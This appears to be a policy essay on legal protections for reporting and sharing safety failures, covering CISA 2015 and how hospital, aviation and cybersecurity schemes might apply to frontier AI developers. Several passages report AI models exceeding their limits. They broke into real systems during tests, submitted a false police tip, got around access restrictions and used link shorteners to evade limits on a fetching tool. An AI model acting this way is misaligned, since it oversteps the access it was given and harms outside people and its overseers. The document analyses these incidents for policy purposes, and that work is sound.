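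Participation grew for four years and then fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, although the Act was in force throughout. The Inspector General first reported the decline in September 2024. By then the number of participants was at its lowest since 2017, according to The Record. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

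Legal risk does not seem to have caused either decline. The Inspector General blamed the loss of participants mainly on the cybersecurity agency's weak efforts to recruit and keep them, according to SC World's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. The number of indicators fell mostly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped sharing over security concerns.

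The recovery in 2024 depended almost as much on a single participant. A cybersecurity company that joined in March supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to everyone and 83% of those in a separate federal collection. The yearly total adds the two collections, so it probably counts most of that company's roughly 4.4 million indicators twice. Without them, the total would have been about 1.5 million, only modestly higher than the year before.

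The number of indicators is also a poor measure of how useful they were. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reviewed the system's best years for participation and found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The Commerce Department later complained that many indicators lacked enough context to show whether they were still relevant. One Treasury security team chose not to receive indicators through the system. The private participants the Inspector General interviewed found the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 organizations it contacted gave feedback. The system costs about $1 million a month to run.

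In the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Justice Department reported that some companies still believed sharing threat information could create antitrust problems, even though the Act's antitrust exemption had been public for almost ten years. Others feared that cooperating with law enforcement would hurt their business or attract regulators. Nobody counted these companies, but their concerns cast some doubt on Schnabel and Crane's argument that the Act greatly improved certainty.

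There is little sign that prosecutors have made much use of shared threat information. Senior prosecutors who review hacking cases generally could not recall using it as evidence, although the Justice Department does not keep count. This gives only limited reassurance to companies that fear their regulators, because it concerns criminal cases.

Companies may have left the government's system without sharing any less, because they can also share through their industry's sharing center. Cybersecurity officials told the Inspector General that some organizations prefer information tailored to their own industry, which these centers can provide. The centers existed before the 2014 statement and the Act, so companies did not need an exemption to begin cooperating. But that history does not establish how many warnings they withheld before 2015, or whether the Act persuaded them to share more.

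### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

Congress wrote the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and failed to renew it in time. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) warned clients that they had lost the Act's protections against lawsuits, antitrust claims, public-records requests and regulators' use of shared information. Companies kept the protections for anything they had shared before the Act expired.

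The bill that reopened the federal government on November 12 renewed the Act until January 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). The Act then lapsed again for a few days, until a spending bill signed on February 3 extended it to September 30 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). In September, Congress extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

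If the Act encourages companies to share, they should have shared less during its first lapse, which lasted six weeks. Supporters of renewal expected them to. But in May 2026, after both lapses, the Congressional Research Service still only predicted that companies "may be less willing" to share without the Act, and it gave no figures showing a decline. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, likewise stressed that companies had gone six weeks without legal protection.

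Even good figures would be hard to interpret. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, during which the cybersecurity agency planned to send most of its staff home, so a fall in sharing with the government might have had nothing to do with legal risk. One company also dominated the automated system in 2024, and a decision by that company could have changed the total more than all other participants combined.

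Steady sharing during the lapse would not show that the Act was useless either, because many companies had reason to expect a quick renewal and the rule of reason still protected ordinary technical warnings. The fairest test would compare messages within private sharing centers before, during and after the lapse, since the shutdown should have affected those centers less. The comparison would need to include what the messages said, because lawyers could have allowed routine alerts while stopping franker ones.

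The repeated deadlines make it harder for companies to build a sharing program around the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that companies found it difficult to know whether they could rely on the Act or make long-term plans. An Act with an expiry date can end as suddenly as the 2000 guidelines did, even when most of Congress supports it.

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has been the main obstacle to a long renewal. He wants any such renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In November, business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a renewal of several years.

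On December 8, three days before the Act was due to expire, House members introduced a bill to fund the government until March 19, 2027, that would extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026). Paul is due to give up the chair in the new year, when Democrats take control of the Senate, so a longer renewal may become easier.

### The 2022 law on reporting incidents

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires certain organizations to tell the cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA 2015 supports a continuous exchange of warnings in every direction, which may prevent an attack, whereas the 2022 law collects occasional reports about attacks that have already happened.

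Congress gave these compulsory reports stronger protection in court than the voluntary warnings. A litigant cannot obtain a report through discovery or use it as evidence, and the same rule covers drafts and other documents that a company creates solely to prepare the report. The public cannot request the report from the government, and submitting it does not waive a privilege. Regulators generally may not base an enforcement action on information they learned only from the report.

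The words "sole purpose" keep the protection narrow. If a similar law applied to the infusion pumps, the developer's report to the government would stay out of court, but the engineer's four-page analysis would not, because the engineer wrote it to explain and fix the fault. A hospital's privilege is much broader, because the court in *BayCare* rejected any such limit.

This design answers one objection to compulsory reporting, that companies will write as little as possible for fear of lawsuits. A company has less reason to leave the cause out of a report if plaintiffs cannot read it. But the law does not encourage the internal investigation needed to find the cause, and the lawyers who tell investigators not to write up data breaches would have the same reasons to give that advice.

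The duty to report begins only when a final rule takes effect. The cybersecurity agency proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover more than 300,000 organizations. It missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and then set a target of May 2026. Under the proposal, a large AI developer could count as part of the information technology sector and would probably have to report the theft of its model weights. The developer would not have to report that a model had deceived its testers unless the deception was part of a serious attack on a computer system.

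## Whether these protections suit AI developers

The hospital, aviation and cybersecurity schemes each protect against a different threat, so a developer covered by a copy of one would still face the other threats. For aviation, the table covers NASA's reporting system but not the airlines' own programs.

| | Hospital errors | Aviation hazards | Cybersecurity threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Hospitals, using entries by their staff | Individual pilots, controllers and other aviation workers | Companies |
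| What threat the law lifts | Use of the analysis in a lawsuit | An FAA fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation | Antitrust claims and other suits over the act of sharing |
| Who receives the report | A patient safety organization on the federal list | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | Other companies, or the government through DHS |
| What stays discoverable | Charts, emails and other records from outside the safety system | Whatever the pilot or airline has kept | The company's own files |
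| Who can act on it | The hospital, and other members that the organization advises | The FAA, airlines and manufacturers | Any company that receives the warning |

The pump engineer would gain most from the hospital scheme, because the injured patient's lawyers are the main threat to a candid report. To warn four rivals, the engineer would also want the antitrust exemption from the cybersecurity scheme. But these schemes rely on features of their industries, only some of which frontier AI developers share.

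### What to report, and to whom

A pilot can tell when she has left her assigned altitude, but developers have no comparable standard for what a model should have done. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a public monitor that classifies an event as an "AI incident" if it caused harm and an "AI hazard" if it plausibly could have. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classifies the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as a hazard because nobody had yet suffered harm. By the same test, the forty infusion pumps would be a hazard and the injured patient an incident. The distinction helps sort known events, but it does not help an engineer decide which of a model's many odd actions are worth reporting.

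Developers currently decide for themselves which events to report. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the next month Anthropic published a report on "unintended" actions. Outsiders cannot tell whether an event one company reported would have met the other's standard, so comparing the number of reports would mean little.

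It is also unclear who could receive safety reports about AI, as NASA does for aviation. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has technical staff and cannot fine developers, but it is part of a government that has restricted access to one developer's models over security concerns. A company that privately reported a dangerous ability in its product might reasonably fear losing the right to sell it.

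The White House has created another possible recipient of safety information, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, adds that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Developers might trust such a body more than a regulator, but the public would have less reason to trust it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has more experience of receiving companies' warnings than any other federal agency, but it is "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

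A private evaluator such as METR may be the closest thing AI has to NASA. While Anthropic was assembling test transcripts for METR, it found some that its own search had missed, which showed a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 seven months earlier. METR had not yet read anything, so having to prepare records for an outsider helped expose the problem. However, METR cannot offer a developer a privilege or make one fix a fault.

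### Few penalties to escape

The FAA's waiver attracts reports because a pilot who loses her license cannot work. AI engineers don't need a license, and the mistakes they would report are usually the model's rather than their own. Their main worry is how their employer will react to the report. A promise from the developer not to punish staff, like the one in the airlines' action programs, would address that worry better than a waiver from a regulator.

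The value of immunity to a company depends on the size of the fine it would avoid. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $10 billion. California's maximum penalty for breaking its frontier AI law is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of that revenue, so few executives would disclose an embarrassing failure to avoid it. The European Union can fine the same company up to 3% of its revenue, or $300 million. Offering immunity could therefore persuade companies to disclose failures in Europe, but US states would probably have to raise their penalties first. Evidence from environmental audits is consistent with this, since companies were more likely to disclose violations when they had recently faced enforcement.

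Developers fear private lawsuits more than state fines, and only Congress or the courts can change what evidence plaintiffs may use. That makes the hospital scheme more relevant than the aviation one, though it also withholds the most evidence from injured people.

### Removing names in a small industry

NASA can publish pilots' reports anonymously because there are so many pilots. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so removing a company's name from a report does little to hide its identity.

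Suppose a sharing body publishes a report from one of five developers without naming the developer. A reader who guesses at random has a one in five chance of being right. If the report shows that the model was already controlling hospital equipment, and only two of the five developers sell such a model, the chance rises to one in two. One further detail, such as the month of release, could identify the developer.

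Rivals can identify the author more easily than outsiders can, because each of the other four developers knows that it did not write the report. A random guess by one of them has a one-in-four chance of being right. If that developer is one of the two that sell models to hospitals, it knows that the report came from the other.

If the report came from one of 5,000 hospitals instead, a detail true of two-fifths of them, the same share as before, would still leave 2,000 candidates. A detail true of only one hospital in a hundred would leave 50. If each detail halved the number of candidates, a reader would need about 12 details to identify the hospital but only two or three to identify the AI developer.

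These figures assume that every developer is equally likely to be the source, but readers often know more. They may know, for example, that a company has just withdrawn a product or announced a review. The sharing body could delete more details, but the cause of the failure often identifies the company, and other developers need to know the cause. The national database of hospital errors lost much of its value when officials removed identifying details, even though it covered far more hospitals than there are AI developers, which made each one harder to identify.

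The same problem affects individuals. A developer may employ thousands of people, but perhaps a dozen worked on the permission check in the pump case, and fewer knew about the colleague's warning in the spring. A manager could probably work out who had reported it.

Developers would do better to keep the names and limit who can read them. Recipients could promise not to use the information for product plans, and a statute could keep the exchange out of lawsuits. Cybersecurity centers already restrict how members may pass on warnings. But the public would learn less than it does from NASA's database, and a regulator or auditor would need access to check that members were not hiding serious dangers.

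A small industry also produces too few voluntary reports to reveal many patterns, but AI developers have written records of what their models did, which doctors mostly lack for their own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four break-ins that the company already knew about and no others as serious. A developer that searches its logs well can find incidents without waiting for anyone to report them, much as airlines do by routinely analyzing flight recorder data.

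### Failures that other developers could repeat

Sharing is worthwhile only if one developer can learn something useful from another's failure. The best recent evidence comes from cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude. Claude broke into real organizations' systems four times, each time during a test built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

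OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that same July. The UK AI Security Institute then disclosed a problem with its test of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organizations.

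The technical causes differed, but a short warning to check which systems a test can reach would have been relevant to all three organizations, and it would not have revealed how anyone trains a model. The earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026. If the company had noticed it then and told other developers, they could have checked their own tests months before the attack on Hugging Face, although nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

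Explanations that depend on how a model was trained are harder for other developers to use. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The company is changing its training in response. Another developer could test its own model for persistence, but the same training change might not work on it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the details private.

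### Claude's false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

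The best-known case began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and Claude filled in the tip form as a witness who recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive", but it had not ruled out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A rule that required developers to report only cases where a model broke its instructions might therefore have missed the false tip.

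The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, so a law requiring it to report every discovery immediately could have shortened the 81-day delay by at most nine days. Nothing public suggests that fear of a lawsuit slowed the search. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company began reviewing transcripts in July, started with cybersecurity tests and looked for the most severe incidents before widening the search.

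Under the hospital scheme, Anthropic could have kept its analysis of the failure out of court, including any discussion of why nobody had forbidden form submissions. If the murder victim's family had sued, their lawyers could still have obtained the transcript, just as a patient's lawyers can obtain a medical chart. The privilege would not have helped Anthropic find the tip sooner. It might have encouraged a fuller internal review, but a less open company could have used it as a reason to publish nothing.

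Under the aviation scheme, an employee could have reported the tip to a neutral body, which could have alerted the police and other developers within a day or two. But NASA allows people ten days to report after they knew or should have known of a violation, and Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip. It is also unclear what penalty a regulator would have waived. Knowingly giving the police false information is a crime in Pennsylvania, and the aviation waiver excludes crimes, though nobody at Anthropic appears to have known that Claude was writing the tip. The public version of the report would have omitted Anthropic's name, but the police named the company in their own statement.

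Of aviation's safety practices, routine monitoring like the airlines' flight-data programs might have helped most. A weekly search for forms submitted on real websites could have cut the 72 days to seven or fewer.

**The cybersecurity scheme** was in force at the time. The server flaw is a security vulnerability, so Anthropic could have described it to other developers with the Act's protection. Its account of how Claude got past the access token would probably qualify too. The false tip fits much less well because, although it put false information into a police database, Claude submitted it through a form open to everyone and did not have to defeat a security control. The Act would have protected Anthropic's warnings without affecting its liability for what Claude did. It would also have stopped a federal agency from releasing its copy of a protected warning to reporters.

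Anthropic published its report without special legal protection, which weakens the claim that developers must have it before they will disclose failures. But as Rijo notes, the report omits how many incidents the company found, how many transcripts it reviewed and how often the behaviors occurred. Anthropic said it withheld organizations' names and some details at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons explain the missing names better than the missing totals. In September, the company had published the number of transcripts it searched when looking for more serious incidents, so it can release such figures when it chooses, and a reporting duty could require it to do so.

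The report also omitted the consequences, which other people had to supply. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which relies on other outlets' reporting, states that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

### Incident databases and sharing centers

Several groups have designed systems specifically for AI. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, launched the AI Incident Database in 2020 to collect accounts of harm, mostly from the press. The OECD's monitor also works from news articles. These databases help researchers find repeated failures, but they depend on somebody else to disclose an event first, so Philadelphia could not have learned from either of them about the tip in August.

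In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed combining mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Public reports would matter in cases like Anthropic's, because outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the developer does.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, focuses on dangerous abilities. A developer that discovered one would tell a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare a defense. This design suits a new hacking ability, because somebody can repair the software it threatens. It is less useful for the pump fault, which the developers themselves must fix.

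The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. It assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish. The federal center does not appear to have opened by early December. KTLA's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, a press release, announced the October 2025 launch of a separate body with the same name.

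In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing center, welcomed the government's interest but wanted it to use the centers that companies already belong to rather than create a new one. That would avoid the years it takes to build trust, though an existing center's members may know more about hackers than about models that deceive their testers.

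More proposals appeared in the summer of 2026. In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). On the same day, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for an "AI threat fusion center", after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. In US government usage, a fusion center pools intelligence from several agencies. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (CyberScoop, 2026) covered a report that urged the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure and put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of protecting models and data centers.

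Legal protection has not kept up with these plans. The Department of Homeland Security created the ANCHOR-CI council to replace an earlier forum where companies and officials discussed threats. The council's charter omits the earlier forum's liability protections, which had made executives confident that they could discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, a health industry information-sharing center, said the government had to address the legal risks that keep companies quiet.

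AI developers already share some information, including through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had shared findings about malicious users with governments and industry partners (Associated Press, 2026). In January 2025, the federal cybersecurity agency released the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (CISA, 2025), a guide to voluntarily reporting cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook relies on CISA 2015 for its legal protections, which could disappear if Congress lets the Act lapse again.

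Most of the government's plans concern attacks on AI systems or attacks that people carry out with them. Those categories exclude unintended behavior, such as a model inventing a murder witness while trying to finish a task. A new center would need an explicit remit to cover such behavior, or its staff might assume that the most unfamiliar failures are outside their responsibility.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

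Academics and hobbyists also find failures when they test models after release, often by trying to make them break their safety rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service often prohibited such testing. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work.

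"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two commitments that companies could make without waiting for Congress. The first is a *legal safe harbor*, in which a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. The developer would treat their work as authorized under the federal computer hacking law, not claim that they unlawfully bypassed technical controls on copyrighted material, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

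A *technical safe harbor* would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, offer an independent review of research proposals, explain how to appeal a suspension, and restore accounts it suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, stop if they came across private data, and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal.

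The hardest term to settle is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues argued that such a promise gives researchers little security, and they wanted someone other than the developer to be able to judge the researcher's conduct afterward. Their proposal protects only people who can show that they followed the rules, so criminals could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, as a developer might fear.

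The evidence that legal fear deters safety research is limited. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such research, and they acknowledged that this left out anyone already discouraged by the risks. But the legal threat was real. OpenAI had asked a court to dismiss part of the New York Times' copyright suit by arguing that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to research on model safety.

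*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, went further. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs at every major developer that would accept more than traditional security bugs, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every company the flaw might affect. In the pump case, the shared infrastructure would let an outsider who found the faulty permission check in one model alert five developers at once.

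These safe harbors are easier to defend than a privilege for company reports because they do not deprive injured people of evidence. However, a developer can waive only its own claims, not those of a university whose server a researcher's AI agent breaks into, and it cannot protect anyone from prosecution. Outsiders also cannot search a company's private transcripts, so they could not have found the false police tip.

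### Attackers, differences between developers, and outsiders

A warning about a weakness can help people who want to exploit it. Suppose each company that receives a warning has a 2% chance of leaking it before the repair is ready. If a developer tells four rivals, the chance of at least one leak is about 8%. If it tells 100 companies, the chance is about 87%. The small number of frontier AI developers, which makes anonymity so difficult, therefore helps keep warnings secret. A sensible approach would be to send the full details only to the few developers that need them and give everyone else a general description until the repair is ready.

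Delaying disclosure does not solve every case. Ninety days may be enough to fix a permission check but not to retrain a model that tends to evade restrictions, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. In those cases the developer has to weigh the benefit of sharing to defenders against a danger that may be permanent, and it may be right to share only a test that reveals the weakness.

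Skeptics also argue that developers differ too much to learn from one another. Hospitals use many of the same drugs and devices, while each AI company trains its own models by methods it keeps secret. This difference is a good reason to expect little from sharing explanations of training failures. The argument is weaker for test environments, web browsers, permission systems and outside contractors, where the failures of 2026 suggest that companies can easily make similar mistakes.

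The most serious objection is that a scheme run by and for developers can leave out the people whom developers harm. A pilot who reports a hazard may be saving her own life, but when Claude sent the false tip, the people with most at stake were detectives and a grieving family, none of whom had agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic could have warned every other frontier developer on September 28 without telling the detectives or the family.

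A legal protection could come with a duty to notify affected outsiders, as US states require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal data. If the deadline had been 72 hours from discovery, Philadelphia would have heard by October 1 instead of October 7. The notice would need to include only the facts, so the company could keep its analysis privileged.

An AI center should also accept reports from outsiders. If it refused them, as some patient safety organizations refuse reports from patients, it would lose useful information. One case in Anthropic's October report involved da.gd, a link-shortening service that Claude had used to get around its limits, and the service's operator had contacted Anthropic.
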